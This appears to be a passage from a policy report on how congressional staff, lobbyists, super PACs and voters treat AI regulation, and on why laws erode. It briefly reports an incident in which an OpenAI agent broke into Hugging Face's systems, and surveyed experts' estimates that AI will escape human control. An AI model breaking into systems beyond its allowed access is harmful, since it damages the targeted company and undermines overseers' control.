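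Aides' own opinions were one likely cause of their errors. Those who agreed with a policy gave higher estimates of public support than those who disagreed, by 17 points on infrastructure and 36 points on background checks. Psychologists call this egocentric bias, the habit of using one's own beliefs as a guide to other people's. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were also less accurate than those who relied on unions and citizens' groups. This is only a correlation. Conservative aides may prefer those groups but misjudge their districts for other reasons.

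Aides with more years in Congress were no more accurate than those with fewer. On background checks, Republican aides in close races were more accurate than those in safe seats, but aides who expected their member to win by two points were still off by an estimated 43 points.

Two experiments within the survey tested the influence of organised groups. In one, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill, and the researchers randomly varied who had sent them. Among aides told the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% considered the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group. Only 17 to 36 aides saw each version, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

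The other experiment asked an embarrassing question indirectly to get honest answers. Aides said how many statements on a list were true of them, without saying which. Half saw four statements about people who had given them a new perspective on a policy. The other half saw the same four plus one about a group that had given their member campaign money. Aides with the longer list said an average of 3.30 statements were true, compared with 2.84 for the shorter list, so the researchers estimated that about 45% of aides had changed their perspective after speaking with a donor group. The standard error is 27 points, so the plausible range runs from nobody to almost everybody, and the experiment is weak evidence of how common this is.

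### Whether staff now underrate voters' interest in AI

In April 2026, 6% of aides placed AI among voters' top three issues. The other 94% were right, since AI was not in the top three in any of that year's general polls. The 6% figure is not an estimate of how many voters care about AI, so it doesn't show that aides underestimated public concern. An aide who thought AI was voters' fourth concern would have left it out, as would one who thought it was their fortieth.

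Egocentric bias, in which aides project their own priorities onto voters, would also have the opposite effect on staff. Aides who care about AI would assume that their constituents do too, and the April result shows little sign of this.

People in Washington may not have foreseen how quickly anger about data centres would grow. President Trump had announced a "ratepayer protection pledge", meant to stop data centres from raising household electricity costs. In March, 56% of the lobbyists surveyed expected it to help Republicans in the midterms, though only 5% expected it to help significantly. By 20 August, Axios (2026) was reporting that hostility to data centres had forced campaigns in both parties to change course.

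This evidence is indirect because the lobbyists were judging one proposal rather than the whole subject. Some staff may also have thought of data centres as an energy issue. In April, 14% of staff, and 19% of Republican staff, put energy among voters' top three concerns. So staff ranked AI about right in the spring, but they probably underestimated how strongly some communities felt about data centres.

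Staff may also be wrong about voters' positions on AI, the kind of error Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues studied. No one appears to have asked aides how many of their constituents favour testing AI models and then compared the answers with polls. Their 2016 results suggest that aides who get most of their information from technology companies would underestimate that support. An aide who correctly believes voters are not thinking about AI also has less reason to find out what they want.

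### Where staff attention comes from

Lobbyists prompt much of the attention that staff give AI. *Generative Influence*, a study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues at least once in 2025. This count includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and a lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026) reports that lobbyists began shifting their efforts from the White House to Congress in March, after the administration published a framework for AI policy.

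Universities and companies also teach staff about AI. In February, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited a policy assistant on a House science subcommittee to an AI seminar for senior congressional staff, according to a filing with the House Committee on Ethics (2026). The assistant's invitation suggests that the audience may have been broader than the seminar's title implies. Incidents also create work for staff. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing.

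Expertise at Congress's three main support agencies, which cover research, auditing and budgets, has fallen by 45% since the mid-1970s, according to Noveck (2025). She added that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, had shifted responsibility for complex subjects from federal agencies to congressional offices. Under that decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so staff have more reason to settle technical details in the text of a bill.

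Outside organisations have filled some of the shortage by paying for fellows, specialists who work temporarily in a congressional office. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics said the arrangement drew Congress towards speculative dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination, and pointed to the foundation's ties to leading AI companies. Horizon replied that it does not direct the fellows' work. That December Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

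The critics have a point even if funders never instruct fellows, because a programme that selects people who already study catastrophic risk will bring that subject into the office, while one that selects engineers from industry will bring different concerns. But an office without a fellow is not neutral either, because its aides will probably learn more of what they know from lobbyists. The available surveys do not compare offices with and without fellows, so they cannot show how much the programmes have changed Congress's priorities.

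Aides' own use of AI is another influence. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), which draws on the Penta survey, reports that six in ten policymakers used AI at least once a day. The share who said it informed their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%). Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over regulation, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026). An aide who knows AI mainly as a chatbot that drafts memos may find it hard to judge a rule for AI agents that can break into computer systems.

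Staff also pay close attention to one another and to the press. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes a program called Caucus Pulse, which an aide to the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries built with an AI model. Over about six weeks it processed 114,647 social media posts, mostly from House members and journalists. After a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, resigned in September with a public warning about AI, the program generated a memo that recommended "hearings/oversight" rather than a bill. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material. The posts would have shown him what other politicians and reporters were discussing, which is a poor guide to what voters care about.

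### How quickly staff turn over

Senior staff stay longer than Congress's reputation for turnover suggests. The aides surveyed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had worked for their member for an average of about five years and in Congress for nine. In Punchbowl's November 2025 survey, 49% of respondents had worked in Congress for at least ten years (73% in the Senate and 41% in the House).

Congress's roughly 12,000 aides are 27 years old on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies, so most of them can't have worked there long. A chief of staff may decide how a member votes on an AI bill, but a younger legislative assistant often handles the subject day to day. If that assistant leaves, the office can lose most of what it knows about AI. Fellows usually leave after a year or two unless the office hires them.

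Elections bring larger staff changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and the majority party appoints most committee staff, so many of the people who drafted AI bills in 2026 will lose power or change jobs. Before the primaries of 2 June, Penta Group expected the next Congress to have one of the largest groups of new members in history. New members hire new staff, many of whom will start without the agreements and technical knowledge their predecessors built up. Regulators can take years to put a law into effect, and by then few of the aides who negotiated it may remain to defend or explain it.

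### The problems each group has in mind

Voters have been most interested in AI's effects on household life: electricity bills, nearby data centres, jobs and chatbots' effects on children. Congressional staff deal with some of these subjects too. In November 2025, 75% of senior aides were concerned that layoffs at America's largest companies would continue and spread, although the question did not mention AI. They also ranked protecting children online second, after cryptocurrency, among the technology subjects most likely to become law.

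Other parts of the staff agenda rarely come up outside Washington. The draft Great American AI Act, as Mintz describes it, would require AI developers to be transparent and submit to outside audits, and would block state laws on AI development for three years. Many voters who want AI regulated would struggle to say whether they support the bill, since it would add federal rules but suspend state ones. In March, 71% of lobbyists wanted Congress to have the main responsibility for regulating AI, while most of the aides in the Capitol Pulse survey preferred that Congress share it with the states.

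National security specialists focus on threats even further from voters' daily concerns. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, some in Congress. When asked for the three greatest threats from advanced AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation, and 39% people gradually handing over control to AI systems. A majority also thought AI would make a conflict between the United States and China more likely to escalate.

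Respondents' estimates of severe risk were high but varied widely. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. One in four saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. Among those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

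The survey can't show how highly officials in general rank AI, because 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. It is better evidence of what specialists mean by the subject. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, supported the work, which could have affected the choice of questions. The survey closed just before the Hugging Face incident became public, so the answers are not a reaction to the summer's security incidents (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the specialists also worried that the government's dependence on industry expertise could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

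Local officials fall between these specialists and voters. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Asked about the coming decades, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 48% expected fewer jobs in their area. Between the two surveys, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT, support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

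Despite this support, 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt they knew too little to make them. By 2026, councils such as the one in Wilmington, Ohio, were deciding whether to allow data centres. In 2023, few officials would probably have thought of a vote to rezone land for a data centre as a decision about AI.

The gap between elite and public attention to AI therefore varies by issue. It is probably widest on preemption, chip exports and severe risks from the most capable models, and narrower on jobs and children. On electricity, the public may be paying more attention than elites. Only 7% of the policymakers Penta surveyed put energy production among the three areas most in need of regulation, while voters' complaints about power bills were reshaping campaigns.

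### When anger about data centres would help a testing law

Voters and legislative staff have different problems in mind, so more attention from voters will not automatically protect the laws that staff write. For example, a law might require developers to pass government-designed tests before they release a powerful AI model. A voter might want strict rules on both data centres and model testing, but now give data centres a weight of 0.12 in her choice of candidate and model testing a weight of 0.01.

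Candidate C would ban new data centres, which puts him 1 point from her on a 10-point scale, but he would repeal the testing law, which puts him 8 points from her. Candidate D supports the testing law exactly as she does but welcomes data centres, an issue on which they are 8 points apart. If the candidates agree on everything else, her dissatisfaction is 0.12 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.20 with C and 0.12 × 8 = 0.96 with D. She therefore votes for C because of her anger about data centres, and so helps to elect an opponent of the testing law.

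This case resembles the politics of 2026. In January, Axios (2026) described a contest between the parties over affordability, in which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted technology companies to pay their "fair share" of energy costs. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, reports that Trump signed the ratepayer pledge in March and that House Democrats introduced one bill to protect households from data centres' energy costs and another to study the centres' effects. A politician could support all of these measures and still oppose any testing of AI models.

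The voter's anger about data centres could protect the testing law if Congress linked the two. Suppose the law lets a company build a large data centre only if its AI models have passed the tests. Two years later, the industry asks Congress to remove that condition. One senator votes to keep it, and the voter places him 1 point away from her on data centres. Another votes to remove it, which makes data centres easier to build, and she places him 6 points away. The difference adds 0.12 × 5 = 0.60 to her dissatisfaction with the second senator. If the testing law had stood alone, a vote against it would have added at most about 0.01 × 8 = 0.08.

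*Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test, which gives some reason to think voters would accept such a law. But people who want no data centre at all might see the tests as a way for companies to earn permission to build. Developers could also avoid the condition by renting computers from another company, unless the law covered the building's users as well as its owners. And if electricity prices fell, the weight of 0.12 would probably fall too, and the testing law would lose its protection.

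In 2026 the House Science Committee advanced ten bills together, covering both AI transparency and energy standards for data centres. It has so far kept the two subjects in separate bills, so a later Congress could weaken the transparency rules without having to vote on data centres.

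## Who gains influence when voters are not watching

A member of Congress would lose little support by voting to weaken AI transparency rules if hardly any constituents noticed. The developers that have to follow the rules would watch the vote closely. Many political scientists think this difference in attention gives organised groups the advantage, but others argue that legislators also worry about voters who are not yet paying attention.

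### Why low salience shifts power

Suppose a testing law costs each of five developers $100 million a year and is worth $5 a year to each of 200 million adults. The public gains $1 billion, twice what the developers lose. Yet each developer could spend tens of millions of dollars on repeal and still save money if it succeeded, while an adult who spent an hour writing to Congress would probably use time worth more than the $5 at stake. The economist Mancur Olson argued more generally in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group have little reason to work for a benefit they will receive whether or not they help.

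Legislators therefore hear mostly from the developers. Their staff also need to know whether a test is feasible and what it would cost, and the developers have the best information on both. If reporters aren't covering the bill, few people outside the industry will check the developers' claims. An aide can write a weak rule simply because all the detailed advice came from one side, even if no one offered the legislator money.

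When voters start to care about an issue, reporters have a reason to learn the technical details, and rival politicians have a reason to attack a vote that favours the industry. The developers still have their money and expertise, but they now have to compete for influence.

### Culpepper's quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, calls policymaking on issues that voters ignore "quiet politics". His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, reports that managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries.

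*The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany* (Culpepper 2012) describes how French managers turned to growth through acquisitions in the 1990s and dismantled the shareholdings that had protected companies from takeover, while German managers kept their protections. Politicians said roughly the opposite. A French prime minister called for "economic patriotism", and a German chancellor had expressed openness to hostile takeovers. The rules followed managers' wishes in opposite directions, so a general trend towards freer markets can't explain the results.

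In the Netherlands, the Liberal Party (VVD), which was in government from 1994 to 2006, wanted to weaken companies' defences against takeovers. So did the institutional investors, such as pension funds, that owned many of the shares. Culpepper (2010) recounts in *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition* how a well-organised managers' lobby repeatedly defeated them.

A 1997 committee on corporate governance was one of the managers' successes. Jaap Peters, a former chief executive, chaired it, and its members came from companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange, but not from unions. The committee wrote 40 recommendations for a voluntary code, which companies largely ignored. Finance scholars treat the Peters Committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation. According to the review, Culpepper thinks the committee gave managers what they most wanted, because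 their takeover defences survived.

The managers' opponents had plenty of money and the support of a governing party, so wealth alone does not explain the result. Culpepper gives more weight to managers' capacity to lobby and to how legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Congressional aides who have received almost no direction on AI are in a similar position to the Dutch legislators, and many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them.

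Business's advantage in quiet politics has limits. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) notes that experts chosen by business are likely to face a challenge on a quiet issue when businesses disagree. He also accepts that strong Danish unions, not only businesses, have benefited from quiet politics. AI safety specialists could benefit too, because their fellows in congressional offices depend on expertise and access rather than public pressure.

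Business does not always lose once voters pay attention. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) reviews cases that went both ways. Swiss voters approved limits on executive pay in 2013 with 67.9% in favour, despite business opposition. But Swiss business helped defeat a higher inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave, and German banks won looser European capital requirements by persuading smaller firms and unions that strict ones would reduce lending. AI developers could try the same approach by telling voters that testing rules would lead to job losses or help China.

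### Wilson's typology and an AI testing law

According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson sent students to study regulatory agencies in the late 1970s, partly to test the theory that industries capture their regulators, which he thought was misguided. He concluded that the politics of a policy depends on whether its costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or spread over many. The AI examples in this section are not Wilson's.

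| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: a rule that AI developers must pay publishers for training text | Entrepreneurial politics: a rule that AI developers must test their models |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: a tax break for AI developers | Majoritarian politics: a tax-funded institute for AI safety research |

A testing law mostly fits Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers pay for the testing and the whole public is safer. Wilson thought such laws pass when a skilled advocate, often helped by a scandal or crisis, mobilises people who would otherwise stay out of the argument. Repealing the law would be client politics, because the developers would gain a lot and everyone else would lose a little. That usually doesn't take a crisis.

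The classification isn't exact. Outside auditors would earn money from compulsory testing, so some of the benefits are concentrated. Large developers might also gain if the rules kept smaller competitors out, which the venture capitalists who oppose such rules argue would happen. Preemption of state AI rules resembles client politics, but the state governments that would lose power are well organised.

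*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter by Charles Cameron of Princeton, makes the more basic objection that who bears a policy's costs is partly a result of politics, so it can't be the cause of that politics. For example, a law's drafters can decide whether developers or taxpayers pay for the tests. Cameron instead asks which sides are organised, meaning able to agree on a programme and to reward or punish politicians. In his scheme, politics is entrepreneurial when only a proposal's opponents are organised, and becomes interest-group politics once the proposal's supporters organise too.

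Cameron gives future victims of gun violence as an example of a group that can't organise, because its members don't know they will be victims. Future victims of an AI accident have the same problem, so other people have to organise on their behalf, and by 2026 some of those people had a great deal of money.

### Arnold's reason to fear inattentive voters

Voters who aren't watching still have some influence on Congress, which would otherwise pass far more laws that benefit small groups at everyone else's expense. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), Douglas Arnold explained that legislators consider both voters' present opinions and their "potential preferences", the opinions voters would form if a policy hurt them or an opponent told them about it. An aide might therefore advise against a vote that no constituent has mentioned, because it would look terrible in an advertisement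 two years later.

According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a summary by graduate students, voters are more likely to notice a policy's effects when the effects are large, come soon after the decision, and fall on people who live near one another, and when someone is available to complain about them. A data centre that raises local power bills meets all four conditions. A weaker test for AI models might have no visible effect for years, and the harm could then fall on people anywhere in the country.

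According to Arnold, voters can punish a legislator for a harm only if they notice it, connect it to a government decision, and can see their own legislator's part in that decision. Leaders who want to pass an unpopular measure try to prevent this, for instance by putting the measure into a huge bill that members must accept or reject as a whole.

Arnold's theory implies that a testing law is better protected against some attacks than others. A recorded vote to repeal the law would be easy to trace if a model later caused a disaster. A cut to the testing agency's budget or a two-year delay in making the tests compulsory would be much harder to trace.

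Congress came close to a test of this theory in 2025, when Republican leaders tried to put a restriction on state AI rules into their tax and spending bill. The restriction got its own recorded vote, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. Senators may have feared what voters would think, but governors and state attorneys general were also lobbying hard against the measure, so Wilson's account could explain the result almost as well as Arnold's.

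The political scientist V. O. Key had earlier used the term "latent opinion" for views that politicians expect voters to act on if provoked. Zaller's own book on public opinion emphasised the influence of elites, but he later wrote that he had understated the limits of that influence. He gave hatred of taxes as an example of an attitude that leaders often choose not to challenge. Britain's membership of the European Union shows how fast a neglected issue can become important. Morgan and Ibsen cite a YouGov poll from March 2014 in which only 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, but Britain voted to leave two years later.

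Someone usually has to awaken latent public opinion. In the Niskanen Center interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, a researcher says public anger at banks lost some of its focus after the 2008 financial crisis, until Senator Carl Levin's hearings on Goldman Sachs helped revive it. An AI company that wants to weaken a law has to consider whether someone like Levin will hold hearings after the next accident.

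### How much salience affects policy

The best direct evidence comes from American states, which have different laws on the same subjects. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support for 39 policies in every state, using national surveys and a statistical model like the one Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues applied to congressional districts. They compared majority opinion with the law. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but the law matched the majority's wishes only about half the time.

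Lax and Phillips found that laws matched majority opinion more often on salient issues. Salience was one of the three largest influences, along with term limits and the legislature's professionalism, a measure that includes staff size. This suggests that well-staffed legislatures represent voters better on average, even though individual aides often misjudge what voters want. The study was observational, though, and a law that defies a large majority may itself attract attention.

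*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study, found some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies, and states were more likely to change a law to match opinion when the majority was larger. This is mildly encouraging for AI rules, which very large majorities support in polls. By contrast, a later thesis by Persano, covering policies enacted from 2018 to 2022, found that several technical policies that Persano classed as low in salience matched majority opinion more often than prominent moral issues did. One of them was the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, although it was a prominent issue in many states.

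Legislators' votes agree with public opinion more often than state policy does. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. Policy can agree less often because a popular bill may never come to a vote, or a governor may veto it. These obstacles give an advantage to any group whose main aim is to stop a new law.

Paul Burstein's 2003 review of 30 studies, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases in which researchers had measured its effect. The effect was larger on salient issues and remained strong after researchers accounted for interest groups. But pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news, so these studies provide little evidence about issues that get little public attention. Burstein made this point in a 2006 article, *Why Estimates of the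 Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High*.

Mark Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had taken a position. According to an article in American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Businesses mostly unite on subjects that affect them all, such as taxes or labour law, and voters care about those subjects too. A single industry asking for an exemption in a technical rule attracts less attention. Smith's work therefore supports Culpepper's argument, and it suggests that quiet requests from a few AI developers could matter more than a public campaign by all of American business.

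In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the opinions of middle-income Americans had nearly no effect on policy once they accounted for the views of affluent people and major interest groups. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people near the top tenth of incomes, and recorded the interest groups' positions. Middle-income opinion seemed to predict policy when considered alone. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four in five affluent people supported, compared with 18% of those that one in five of them supported.

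The main reply, *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page can answer that middle-income people get what they want mostly when richer people happen to want it too, and counting wins can't rule this out. But it is hard to estimate the separate influence of two groups that agree so often, so the estimate of nearly zero influence for the middle deserves caution.

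AI rules are probably among the 90%, because such large majorities support them. If so, the more important finding for AI is that interest groups had a substantial independent effect. Gilens and Page also found a strong bias towards leaving policy unchanged, which makes a testing law hard to pass but gives it some protection once it passes.

### Lobbying on AI in 2025 and 2026

AI lobbying grew quickly while most voters were thinking about other things. Lobbying income related to AI reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, with large technology companies in the lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). A quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI that year, by Public Citizen's count, and preemption of state rules was a dominant subject. Exact spending on AI is hard to establish because companies report one quarterly sum for all their federal lobbying and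 don't have to divide it by subject.

Lobbyists concentrated on the White House for more than a year before shifting to Congress in March 2026. Greta Joynes, who leads the technology practice at the lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, told Bloomberg Government that the administration's AI framework had "expanded the scope of engagement". Early access to the people who write such a framework is the kind of advantage Culpepper describes, but the spending alone doesn't show that lobbyists got what they asked for.

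### The AI super PACs

AI money also became very public in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it does not give them money or coordinate its spending with them.

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*.

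Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated non-profit, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donation on elections. Even so, such a gift can free other money for campaigns.

Smaller groups also spent on the safety side. They included Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI company employees and unions of teachers and professors, and Tomorrow Together, which a former Kamala Harris campaign official helps lead. Both are more concerned with the industry's political power than with catastrophic accidents.

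Published totals for the cycle range from about $50 million to $250 million, depending on what they include. The highest, from White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes the cryptocurrency industry.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million (Sledge) | Leading the Future and Public First, congressional primaries only |
| $72.3 million (Gage) | All AI-focused super PACs, spending for or against candidates on record by 6 November |
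| $79 million (Stan) | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests, from a tracker that White runs |
| $250 million (White) | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |

White puts cryptocurrency spending at about $170 million, which leaves $80 million for AI, close to Stan's figure. Gage's total is the most useful for comparing the two sides. The industry's committees spent $27.9 million, and the safety-minded and anti-industry committees spent $44.4 million, or 61% of the total. The count leaves out lobbying, where large technology companies led.

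### Advertisements that leave out AI

Both networks followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to support its allies in both parties and oppose its critics. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in that year's California Senate primary, with advertisements that attacked her character without mentioning cryptocurrency. Leading the Future used a similar method against Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Some of its advertisements criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration enforcement agency.

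Wlezien's model explains why a group might attack a politician on prices because of his vote on AI. If a voter gives AI a weight of 0.01, an advertisement that made a candidate seem 10 points further from her on AI would add only 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 to her dissatisfaction. If she gives prices a weight of 0.40, an advertisement that made him seem just 2 points further from her on prices would add 0.40 × 2 = 0.80. The group can therefore punish the politician for his AI vote without voters ever learning about it, though other politicians will know why the group spent the money.

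In Arnold's theory, legislators fear that an opponent will tell voters about an unpopular vote. A rich group can also make them fear the consequences of a popular vote, which undermines the theory in one respect.

Bores' June primary for a House seat in Manhattan was the most expensive test of the method. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Despite the greater spending on his side, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry saw a prominent critic lose but did not get a friendlier candidate. One race with several candidates can't show whether the money changed the result.

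### The November results

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge, who thinks they had realised how unpopular the industry was. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White calls the same practice among cryptocurrency groups a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyal legislators and improves a group's success rate. Donations to candidates who would have won anyway may make them more willing to listen, even though the money doesn't change who sits in Congress.

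Leading the Future lost the three competitive races that Gage highlights. The largest was South Carolina's Senate race, where the group spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to federal records. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." All 11 candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election also lost, counting a candidate twice if both groups opposed them.

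Party explains these results better than AI does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the 11 targets were Republicans. The Democrats Public First supported won, while most of the Republicans it supported lost. In Florida's 25th district, the industry-funded Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. The elections are therefore poor evidence that voters punished candidates for opposing AI safety rules.

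The losses could still change how legislators behave. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence in Congress comes from fear of their money, and that their defeats have weakened it. The same may be true of Leading the Future, but it has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. A member who expects a close primary might still avoid offending the group.

### Which theory fits AI

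Arnold's theory is the most convincing on data centres, though no single theory fits all of AI policy. Politicians in both parties changed their positions on data centres before the general election. Few voters called them their top issue at the time, but many could see one being built and knew which officials had approved it.

Rules for the most capable models fit Cameron's version of interest-group politics better. Voters give these rules little weight, as quiet politics requires, but the industry is divided and both sides have money and expertise. Anthropic's support for rules that would apply to its own models is unusual in Wilson's scheme. The company may think the danger is serious, or it may expect the rules to cost its competitors more than itself. Its donations are consistent with either motive.

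Culpepper's theory is most plausible for the details that neither voters nor campaign donors follow, such as the definition of a covered model or the wording of a reporting deadline. Safety groups can contest those details only as long as they can pay people to read the drafts. Public First depends heavily on Anthropic and its staff. If Anthropic stopped supporting regulation, developers could face almost no opposition on the technical rules, much like the managers on the Peters Committee.

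## What makes a law last

Durability is the extent to which a law keeps its force over time, in its text, funding and enforcement. Erosion is the weakening of a law without repeal, and it can happen even if the text never changes. For example, if the safety groups that check draft AI rules ran out of money, developers would have little need to get a testing law repealed. They could ask for a later start date, a narrower definition of the models it covers, or a smaller budget for the agency that runs the tests.

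### How laws fail

American laws lose their force in at least eight ways:

| Form of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Legislators remove the law or part of it | Congress repealed most of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 in 1989 |
| Amendment | Legislators change the text but keep the law | In 2017 Congress cut the penalty for having no health insurance to $0 |
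| Delay | Legislators or officials postpone the start | Congress twice postponed a 2010 tax on expensive employer health plans, then repealed it before anyone had paid it |
| Defunding | Legislators stop paying for the work | Congress ended the budget of its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 |
| Non-enforcement | Officials ignore violations | In January 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it |
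| Preemption | A federal law displaces a state law | A federal anti-spam law displaced most of a stricter Californian one in January 2004 |
| Court reversal | Judges strike down the law or narrow it | In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules |
| Drift | The world changes and nobody updates the law | Congress has kept the minimum wage at $7.25 an hour since 2009, and by 2025 it bought about a third less |

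Several of these have affected the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, although its opponents never managed to repeal all of it. Scheffler (2024) finds that Congress and the courts have removed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect and some "with remarkably little fanfare". Scheffler blames this partly on "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that help a law pass but make it easier to undo. A late start date can be such a choice. The tax on employer health plans was easier to pass in 2010 because nobody would owe it until 2018, but employers and unions then had eight years to lobby against it.

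A law can also survive on paper after it stops changing what people do. Federal law still requires most Americans to have health insurance, but there is no penalty for going without it. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, yet Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Conversely, a law's effects can outlast it, since a developer that has built a testing team might keep testing its models after Congress repealed the requirement. Judging whether an AI testing law has lasted would require checking whether developers still test the models it was written for, and whether bad results ever change a release.

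### Why repeal is rare

A bill to repeal a federal law has to pass the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and then get the president's signature. Political scientists call these stages veto points, because opponents can stop a change at any of them.

Repealing a law is harder than passing a new one, although both face the same veto points. In *Undoing Past Policies*, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa explains that the sponsors of a new law can change its contents and trade votes until they have a majority. The sponsors of a repeal have less to bargain with, because the vote is usually between the present law and whatever came before it. The party that passed the law also has a reason to defend it, whether or not it works, because the law is part of the party's reputation. With Nathaniel Birkhead, Ragusa sorted every bill introduced in Congress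 over 60 years into repeals, amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills and new laws. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

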